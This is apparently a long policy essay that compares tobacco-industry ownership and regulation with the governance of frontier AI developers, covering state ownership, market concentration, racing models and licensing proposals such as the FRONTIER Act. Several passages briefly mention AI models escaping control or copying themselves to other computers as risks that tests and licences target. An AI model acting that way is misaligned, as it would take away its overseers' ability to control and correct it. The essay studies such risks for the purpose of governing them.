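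Thailand protected health policy from its tobacco monopoly but did not use the monopoly to carry out that policy. Its officials could regulate a state company and a multinational at the same time, and they seem not to have needed to own either. The treaty's guidelines recommend a similar separation, but they are not binding and are inconsistent about state companies. They advise governments to treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other, yet exempt governments that own one from the advice not to invest in tobacco.

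### Selling the monopoly

The break-up of the Soviet Union was the largest test of whether privatisation removes any conflict of interest created by state ownership. By the end of 2000, transnational tobacco companies had invested more than $2.7 billion in ten of the 15 successor states. Between 1991 and 2000, cigarette production rose by 96% in the countries that received this investment and by 11% in the others. Consumption across the region rose by about 40%, mostly in the countries with investment.

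Comparing these countries is better than comparing one country before and after a sale, because they had all recently left the same economic system. But the companies chose where to invest, and they presumably preferred countries where they expected sales to grow. War and economic collapse kept them out of some other countries. The Soviet Union had also run short of cigarettes around 1990, so a rise from 1991 partly reflects the end of that shortage. Some of the new factories also made legal cigarettes that replaced smuggled ones, which official figures leave out. The 85-percentage-point difference in production therefore overstates the effect of foreign ownership on smoking.

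Changes in price and marketing are a plausible cause of much of the rise in smoking after privatisation. Gilmore, Fooks and McKee reviewed the research on privatisation in 2011 and concluded that private owners advertise more, distribute better and charge less, and that more people smoke and start younger as a result. They also found that the economic gains may be smaller than expected, because buyers avoided competitive tenders and negotiated long tax holidays. In Russia, incomes and wages grew by 12 to 16% a year while the real price of cigarettes fell by more than 40% over a decade, according to *Tobacco control in the Russian Federation*. A higher tax could have prevented that fall under state or private ownership. Governments that must privatise would do better to pass tobacco controls first, while they still own the company that would lobby against those controls.

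Some partial sales were worse for tobacco control than either full state ownership or full privatisation. In 2001 the government of Laos formed a joint venture with Imperial in which it kept a share of the profits but agreed not to raise tobacco taxes, its main way of reducing smoking, until 2026.

Comparisons across many countries have not settled the matter. *Contradictions and Conflicts* found no clear differences in health policy or disease between countries with and without significant state ownership, according to FinChannel. This is weak evidence of no effect, because countries also differ in income, age and smoking history. Tobacco diseases take decades to develop, so who owns a company now has little effect on current lung cancer rates. State ownership also covers arrangements as different as China's and Thailand's, whose effects could be opposite and cancel out in an average.

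### Supplying cigarettes without wanting to sell more

Several researchers have proposed keeping public control of supply while removing the motive to increase it. Ron Borland, an Australian tobacco researcher, proposed in 2003 that a public agency become the only legal buyer of manufactured cigarettes. Manufacturers would compete to supply the agency, which would decide on packaging, ingredients and promotion before selling to shops. A company could no longer increase its sales by advertising to smokers, because the agency would be its only customer. The company could win a contract by offering a less harmful product, if the agency asked for one.

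Cynthia Callard, Dave Thompson and Neil Collishaw went further in 2005 and proposed replacing the cigarette companies with non-profit enterprises that would have a legal duty to reduce smoking. They argued that China Tobacco had failed to reduce smoking because nobody had given it that task, and that a public body could be set up for almost any purpose. The obvious difficulty is buying out the existing owners. If the government borrowed the money and repaid it from cigarette sales, it would need people to keep smoking, like the American states that sold bonds against their tobacco settlement payments.

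In 2010, Anna Gilmore, Robert Branston and David Sweanor proposed a regulator that would leave tobacco companies private but cap the price they charge, as regulators do for water and electricity. Suppose a pack sells for £15. The manufacturer receives £3 of that and spends £1 making and distributing the pack. The regulator caps the manufacturer's price at £1.50, and the government raises the tax by £1.50. The smoker still pays £15, but the manufacturer's profit falls from £2 to 50p and the government collects the difference. The manufacturer has less to spend on lobbying and less to gain from each new smoker.

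The cap would also narrow the range of retail prices. *Reducing tobacco supplier profits and pricing power* models a wholesale cap in England, with a tax rise that keeps the average retail price the same. In the model, the most expensive products become cheaper and the cheapest become more expensive. Hand-rolling tobacco is among the cheapest, so smokers would save less by switching to it. But the government would collect more tax from each pack, which would give it a larger financial interest in sales. Borland's agency could develop the same interest if the finance ministry came to rely on its surplus.

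No country appears to have adopted any of these three plans for tobacco. The nearest example is alcohol in Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, where state shops sell most strong drink, with limited opening hours and no discounts. The Examination reports that these monopolies have helped keep drinking well below the European Union average. High alcohol taxes account for part of that result. Scott Hogg, a doctor who studies state tobacco companies, told the outlet that government control of tobacco might likewise have "some potential" to benefit health. But the Nordic shops have operated for decades under laws that make reducing harm their purpose, and China's government would have to write such a law for China Tobacco against the wishes of everyone who depends on its revenue.

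### Public ownership of frontier AI

For AI, public ownership could mean setting up a government laboratory, nationalising existing developers, or taking a state shareholding. No government is known to have taken over a frontier developer, but there are serious proposals and some smaller steps.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the proposal closest to the non-profit cigarette company. They wanted several governments to found one international laboratory and prohibit the most advanced AI development everywhere else. The laboratory would aim to develop AI safely, and nobody would profit from releasing a model early. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, instead recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most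 mental work. Both proposals would put governments in charge of frontier AI, but the second would give the developer a strong reason to hurry.

So far, governments have built public AI that supplements private AI. Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. It was useful for research but well behind the frontier. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to build the Genesis Mission, an AI platform for science, using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers and with private developers as partners.

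State shareholdings are more common. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has bought into OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. Chinese city governments put money into the developer Zhipu in 2025. That August, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake on those terms gives the government a reason to want a higher share price but almost no say in how the company behaves. A similar stake in a frontier developer would create the same conflict of interest as in Japan Tobacco, without the control that is supposed to justify public ownership.

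The main arguments for full government control of frontier AI concern security and competition. Intelligence agencies know how to protect secrets from foreign spies, and a single project would have no domestic rival to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be drawn into running AI development within a few years because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. A public project could also hold back a dangerous model without going bankrupt, and it would not need the antitrust exemption that private developers want for a slowdown.

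Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against a single Western project later the same year. They thought it might speed up the race with China instead of calming it, but their main worry was that it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, employees can leave for a rival, customers can compare products, and the government can regulate from outside. In a single state project, the people who control the strongest AI would also control the police and the army. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang added in March 2025 that an American crash programme could provoke a rival to sabotage it. These are predictions about something nobody has tried. The tobacco cases cannot confirm or refute the claims about espionage or war, but they are relevant to whether a state honestly regulates an industry it owns.

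### When the state wants an advantage instead of revenue

A government that owned a frontier laboratory would probably care less about its profits than about weapons, intelligence and economic growth. This is not clearly an improvement on China Tobacco, because military advantage is harder to trade against safety than revenue is. If China lost a tenth of its tobacco revenue, it could calculate the shortfall and replace it with other taxes. But a government that delays a model for six months of testing has no way to measure how much advantage it has lost, since that depends on how far a secret foreign programme has got, so officials who want to go ahead can always say that the rival is close.

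The American nuclear programme had the same conflict of interest, even though it didn't depend on sales. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission made the country's bombs, and it later promoted nuclear power while also regulating its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave civilian safety to a separate commission, for much the same reason that Thailand keeps its finance ministry out of tobacco policy. But the new commission had no authority over the weapons factories. In 1949 one of these, the Hanford plant in Washington State, had deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living nearby learned of it only in 1986. A state programme can classify its research, whereas lawsuits eventually forced private cigarette companies to disclose research they had hidden for decades.

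Governments already exempt military AI from some civilian rules, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Defense Department pressed Anthropic in early 2026 to accept any lawful use of its Claude models, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which the company had ruled out. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department reasonably argued that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how to defend the country. But in this dispute the state wanted fewer restrictions than the developer did, and nobody at a state laboratory would have been in a position to refuse.

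A state's conflict of interest is weaker where the state itself would suffer from an accident. The US Navy has run nuclear submarines since 1955 and reports no reactor accidents. Its purpose is military, but it would lose a ship and its crew in a reactor failure, so it has a military reason to keep reactors safe. With tobacco, the harm falls on customers decades after the treasury has spent the money. Frontier AI has risks of both kinds. A state laboratory would have strong reasons to prevent a model from escaping its control or helping a foreign attacker, at least if its leaders took those dangers seriously. It would have much weaker reasons to limit surveillance of the country's own citizens or attacks on someone else's computers.

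A Thai-style firewall for such a laboratory would need inspectors with security clearances, their own technical staff and the power to stop a training run. American experience suggests that the power to stop a run would be the hardest to get. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to oversee safety at the nuclear weapons sites. The board can inspect them and publish recommendations, but the Secretary of Energy, who runs the sites, may reject its advice.

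## How few are the frontier AI developers, and will they stay few?

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how far behind the best model a company can fall and still be included. Published counts range from three to 47. Cigarette companies are easy to count, because a firm that makes cigarettes this year will almost certainly make them next year.

### Three developers or forty-seven

In August 2026 the Center for American Progress wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a clear lead. It also listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Read strictly, that definition would exclude most of the second group.

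*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) refers to "roughly five frontier labs" and argues that a government agency could assess so few itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private auditors. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, gives a range of five to ten American firms.

The larger numbers come from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026. The number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number whose model was the best available at its price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. A mediocre model can qualify if no better model is as cheap, so the eight developers are competitive sellers but not necessarily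 near the frontier.

Market shares are also hard to interpret. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. In July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of OpenRouter usage, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was about 1,150, equivalent to about nine firms of equal size. But OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, and its data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

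The market looked very different when measured by spending at the end of 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported that ChatGPT had 39% of the market for generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone add 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470 points to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the total to 69² + 7² = 4,810. The market has changed a great deal since then, but anyone measuring it still has to decide whether to count partners as competitors.

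### What keeps the group small

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A developer in the third layer has to buy from the first two, where suppliers are fewer. Akimitsu measured several of these markets with the same index:

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models (OpenRouter only) | 19%, one provider | 1,150 |
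| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML of the Netherlands | 10,000 |

The cloud figure is a minimum because the method leaves out the squared shares of small companies. The OECD put the three largest cloud companies' combined market share at 74% in 2023, but the 63% figure comes from a different source, so the apparent fall may not be real.

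ASML's customers can make chips for anyone, so a monopoly in chipmaking does not by itself limit the number of AI developers. It matters because advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and some of the companies that rent them out also build models or own shares in developers. A cloud company can serve its own laboratory first, and its other customers may find it hard to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses for which even a 20% discount would not justify the trouble of switching.

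The cost of training explains more about why there are so few frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra describe a very large cost to train the basic model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and a low one each time somebody uses it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, lasts a year and costs $50 a year to run for each subscriber. A developer with 100 million subscribers breaks even by charging each of them $60 a year, while one with 5 million must charge $250. The same model can also write software, answer medical questions and plan holidays, so a large developer can spread the training cost over many kinds of customer.

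Training has also become more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a long-run trend of such spending growing about 3.09-fold a year. If the trend held, a comparable run in 2026 would cost 130 × 3.09³, or about $3.8 billion. This extrapolation leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

Actual spending in 2026 is enormous. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026, though not all of this is for AI. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $567 million. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) adds that the company had disclosed about $895 billion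 of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A newcomer would have to persuade investors to fund something similar before it had the customers.

Companies with more chips tend to attract better researchers, who want to work on the most advanced models and in turn use the chips more efficiently. Customers also supply data that can improve a model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) contains a mathematical argument that once this feedback is strong enough, the industry will tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. The OECD's finding that leaders at a given price stay ahead for only months suggests that this has not happened so far, though it may yet.

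A sufficiently rich newcomer can still reach the frontier, though staying there is harder. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was among the top three in Korinek and Vipra's ranking. In November 2026 Musk conceded that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

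### Partnerships instead of mergers

Cigarettes are easy to make, and the tobacco companies grew large mainly by buying rivals and former state monopolies. Frontier AI became concentrated before its leading developers began buying one another. The closest equivalent to a tobacco merger was Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, followed in 2023 by DeepMind's merger with Google's own AI laboratory.

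Most of the important deals connect a developer with a supplier of money or computers. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had invested in DeepMind's rival Anthropic, and so had Amazon. OpenAI asked the investors in its October 2024 funding round, who included Nvidia, not to back its competitors. A regulator that hopes each developer will report the others' misconduct should know about these ties, which a count of three leaders leaves out.

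xAI has been part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. This changed a developer's owner but removed no competitor. SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). The purchase gives xAI's models a ready-made group of users, much as cigarette companies bought brands to get their customers.

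Large companies have also absorbed smaller developers without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy". These deals resemble the tobacco pattern more closely, because each left one fewer independent team that might have reached the frontier.

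American authorities could have blocked several of the mergers that concentrated the tobacco industry. Blocking mergers would not prevent concentration in frontier AI, because the cost of training, rather than mergers, keeps the number of developers small. If training at a given level becomes cheap, the group can grow without anyone's permission, whereas cheap machinery never gave small cigarette makers a famous brand.

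### How capabilities spread

The quality-adjusted price of using AI fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year, according to the OECD's index. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a run costing $1 billion would cost $125 million after two years and about $16 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper.

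The most advanced models cost more each year, while a given level of ability costs less. Both trends can continue, so there may always be few developers at the frontier and a growing number who can match the frontier models of two years earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI, which released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in 2024 and within months matched it in mathematics and coding with the much smaller o3-mini.

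A developer can also save money by training its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca this way for less than $600, although they started from a model that Meta had already trained at great expense. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers to train their own models. Distillation cannot easily put a company ahead of the model it copies, but it can help the company come close sooner.

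Open-weight models then make the result available to everyone, after a lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that they trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates rely on standard tests, where a model can do better than in unfamiliar work, so the real lag may be longer.

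On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights despite the gap, because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a tool that SpaceX now owns, among the examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building better American open models.

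The chairs are politicians with a case to make, but usage data support their basic point. Akimitsu found that Chinese models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter's customers care more about price than most, so the share for the whole economy is probably much lower. But Chinese models are legal and some of the best-known US companies use them openly, so it would be hard to call them a fringe product like illicit cigarettes.

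Chinese developers are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, not the two countries' total capacity.

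A shortage on this scale should make it hard for a Chinese company to take the lead. It does less to stop a company from following, since copying last year's abilities takes a fraction of the computing that first produced them. In the sample Akimitsu used, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 "frontier" models of 2025 and American ones released 68. This definition of "frontier" is also loose, since 164 models could not all have been leading, but the figures do show that many teams were not far behind.

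### Would fewer developers be safer?

The case for licensing a few firms often includes the idea that having few is itself a protection, because a crowded race tempts everyone to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a mathematical model with the following assumptions:

- *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
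- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

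In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e*, but only if the AI works, which has probability *s*, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers the expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and the team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the value is above 1. When the value is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each team chooses.

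The results depend on what the teams know. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. When µ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When µ is 5, skill matters far more than recklessness.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
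|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would generally help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

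The last row also shows that safety depends on more than the number of teams. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader far ahead of four rivals will therefore be more careful than either of two evenly matched teams. The leading AI developers have often been close. In Korinek and Vipra's ranking from November 2024, users would have preferred the top model's answer to the fourth model's only about 58% of the time. Reducing five such closely matched companies to three might not make them much more careful.

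The model also suggests that information can be dangerous, since every figure in the top row is at or below those beneath it. This is a problem for licensing, which usually requires developers to disclose what their systems can do. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some results confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the regulator.

Several of the assumptions are questionable. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that developers need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. This is true of ordinary reliability, because few customers would pay for an agent that deletes their files, but less true of precautions against a rare catastrophe, which customers may never notice.

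The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If the regulator could force all five teams in the top row to choose a safety level of at least 0.9 when µ is 1, the risk would fall from 60% to 10%, and a sixth team would not raise it. A safety standard could therefore reduce risk more than a limit on the number of developers, provided that the regulator could measure safety and enforce the standard on every team, neither of which is easy with AI.

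In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. If most of the harm fell on people outside the industry, developers would have even less reason to be careful, however few they were. The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to each other.

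*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses that kind of continuing contest between two firms. Each can pause, develop at full speed or choose a pace in between, while safety research advances at a steady rate. At moderate levels of danger, the same two firms could settle into either a race or a cautious pace, and both outcomes are stable. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms favour caution. But a race remains possible even when safety research nearly keeps up with the fastest possible development, so reducing the industry to two firms would not guarantee restraint.

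Newer work also supports the original idea. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that if an industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, accept that a firm under less competitive pressure may take more account of accidents and misuse. They also warn that if much of the economy depends on one or two models, a single flaw could cause failures everywhere at once.

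These models are theoretical, and none has been tested, as in tobacco research, by comparing many countries with different numbers of firms. They give a modest reason to prefer few developers, and a stronger reason to care about how closely matched the developers are and whether anyone can enforce a minimum safety standard.

### How long would a licence on the leaders last?

If a law licensed only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of their models was the first that could break into well-defended computer networks, the licensing system would cover every developer with that ability until an unlicensed one matched it. Epoch AI's averages suggest this would take about three to seven months.

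The history of GPT-4 suggests that many others would follow. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and had a significant lead that September. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and anyone could download several of them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier abilities become available on a good home computer within about a year. At that point, controlling large data centres would no longer help much either.

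The delay before rivals catch up could grow. If developers keep their most capable models to themselves, rivals cannot train on those models' answers, and the shortage of chips in China may hold back developers there more as training runs grow. A particular dangerous skill may also spread more slowly than general ability does. But a thief who copied a model's parameters could reduce the delay to almost nothing. A reasonable guess is that a licence limited to today's leaders would cover a given dangerous capability for several months and probably not much more than a year.

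Lawmakers could extend the licence requirement to any company that passes a threshold of spending or computing power. This would cover future American entrants like xAI, but it would not cover a developer in Hangzhou or recall a model that people had already downloaded.

A few months could still be valuable. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, the licensed developers can report them to the software's makers, who may fix many of them before attackers have a similar model. But new vaccines and better detection, which would protect against biological weapons made with a model's help, could take years, and the licence would stop being useful long before they were ready.

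## How would licensing an AI developer work, and how much of it exists?

The best-known call for AI licensing came from OpenAI, which would itself need a licence. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers.

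Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought frontier models needed special rules because developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, safeguards can fail after release, and capabilities spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a register so regulators could see who was building what, and enforcement, possibly through licences to develop or release a model.

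Support for licensing then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to oppose state rules on frontier AI, while a consensus grew around the milder idea that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". A year later, the government was deciding when his company could release its newest model.

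### From application to appeal

A licensing law first has to define which companies it covers. American proposals mostly start with the computing used in training, and the usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run that reaches the threshold costs about $140 million.

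Lawmakers usually add financial thresholds to spare small companies. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has three tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, but the July text is still a useful, detailed example of how such a law works.

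| Tier (all above 10^26 operations) | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed organisation judge whether the framework is good enough |

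A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company kept the promises in its framework, so a company that follows a weak framework would pass. Only very large developers have to let an outsider judge the promises themselves.

A company has to exceed both sums to reach a higher tier, so one that spent $20 billion on training but sold nothing could have no more duties than the smallest frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The July text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would keep the law from spreading to harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but dangerous models may also get cheaper to train. At the rate of progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a developer could in 18 months match today's 10^26-operation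 model with about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not apply to it.

Lawmakers must also decide when a developer has to submit a model to the regulator. Release is the obvious point, though training and use inside the company come earlier. Developers also keep changing their models after release, and a regulator that treated each update as a new model could face a flood of applications, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes. The July FRONTIER text defines a "substantial modification" as a change that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as publishing the parameters or adding a feature, and leaves the exact criteria to the regulator. If the criteria are too narrow, a developer can win approval for a cautious version and add a dangerous feature later without a new assessment.

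The applicant then has to prove its case, which is easiest if the model cannot do anything very dangerous, for instance because it fails every test of helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model does well on those tests, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under the July text, which takes the last approach, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the FDA's public health test for new tobacco products.

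Such a test is only as reliable as its estimates. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of a catastrophe is below $50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5%. If one competent evaluator puts the chance at 0.05% and another at 5%, the test does not settle the application. The FDA at least had decades of data on smokers, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency.

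The July text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year by the US government's estimate, but cigarettes would not meet this definition because those deaths do not happen in a single incident. An earlier discussion draft lacked the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but state laws had it, and the July bill followed them.

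Proposals differ on who should judge the evidence. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory tests before release, with the Department of Energy in charge, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has scientists who can handle secrets. The main bills of 2026 would give the role to the Commerce Department, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

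The July FRONTIER text would license examiners instead of developers. An organisation that wanted to assess very large developers would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and get its testing methods approved. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives an examiner a good reason to be strict, and perhaps also to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself.

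Someone in government still has to supervise all this. Khan argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, because the agency needs enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the duties the July bill would give its new regulator, including licensing the examiners, reading confidential incident reports, reviewing the thresholds and advising on emergency orders.

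Review delays matter more for AI than for most products. American law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a new tobacco product, but the agency has often taken far longer. A 180-day review could use up an AI developer's whole lead, based on Epoch AI's estimates of how soon rivals catch up.

A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless the authorities intervene. This protects them from a slow regulator. A new medicine, however, stays off the market until the FDA approves it, however long that takes, which protects the public if the agency is understaffed.

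A regulator with doubts can limit the release to a few vetted customers, demand stronger safeguards or tell the developer to remove a dangerous ability. If it refuses instead, the developer would normally go to court. Judges mostly ask whether an agency followed the law and explained its decision, and seldom redo the science. A developer that wins usually gets a new decision from the same agency, as the vape companies did in the Fifth Circuit. By then its model might be a year old and hardly worth releasing, so the agency's first decision may be final in practice.

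### One licence for the company or one for each model

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to the company rather than to each model. A computing threshold for each model made sense when developers improved models mainly through bigger training runs. Since o1, developers have also trained models to reason and let them work longer on each answer, so a model can be more capable than its original training run suggests. A company's total spending on AI research is harder to disguise, and they suggest $1 billion a year as a possible trigger.

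Supervising the company also covers questions that a review of one model could miss, such as whether an employee could steal the parameters or whether managers ignore warnings from their own safety staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not insist on a licence. A company could be required to disclose its practices and accept inspections without needing permission to operate.

Banking shows that regulators can fail to act firmly against the companies they license. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, and the Fed later concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Closing a bank is so drastic that supervisors issue many warnings first. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users would know that revoking its licence would be at least as hard as closing a bank.

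Requiring approval for each model gives the regulator a credible threat, because it can hold back one release while the rest of the business continues. It also sets a deadline for testing. But a careless company can pass by preparing well for the tests, and the process adds work every time a model changes.

Aviation combines the two systems. The US regulator approves each aircraft design and separately certifies the factory that builds it. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the regulator grounded similar planes for inspection, let them fly again within weeks, and capped how many new ones Boeing could build. An AI regulator with both kinds of authority could likewise respond to poor security at a company without withdrawing a model that had passed its tests, but it would need more staff than a regulator with only one.

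### What the US government did in 2026

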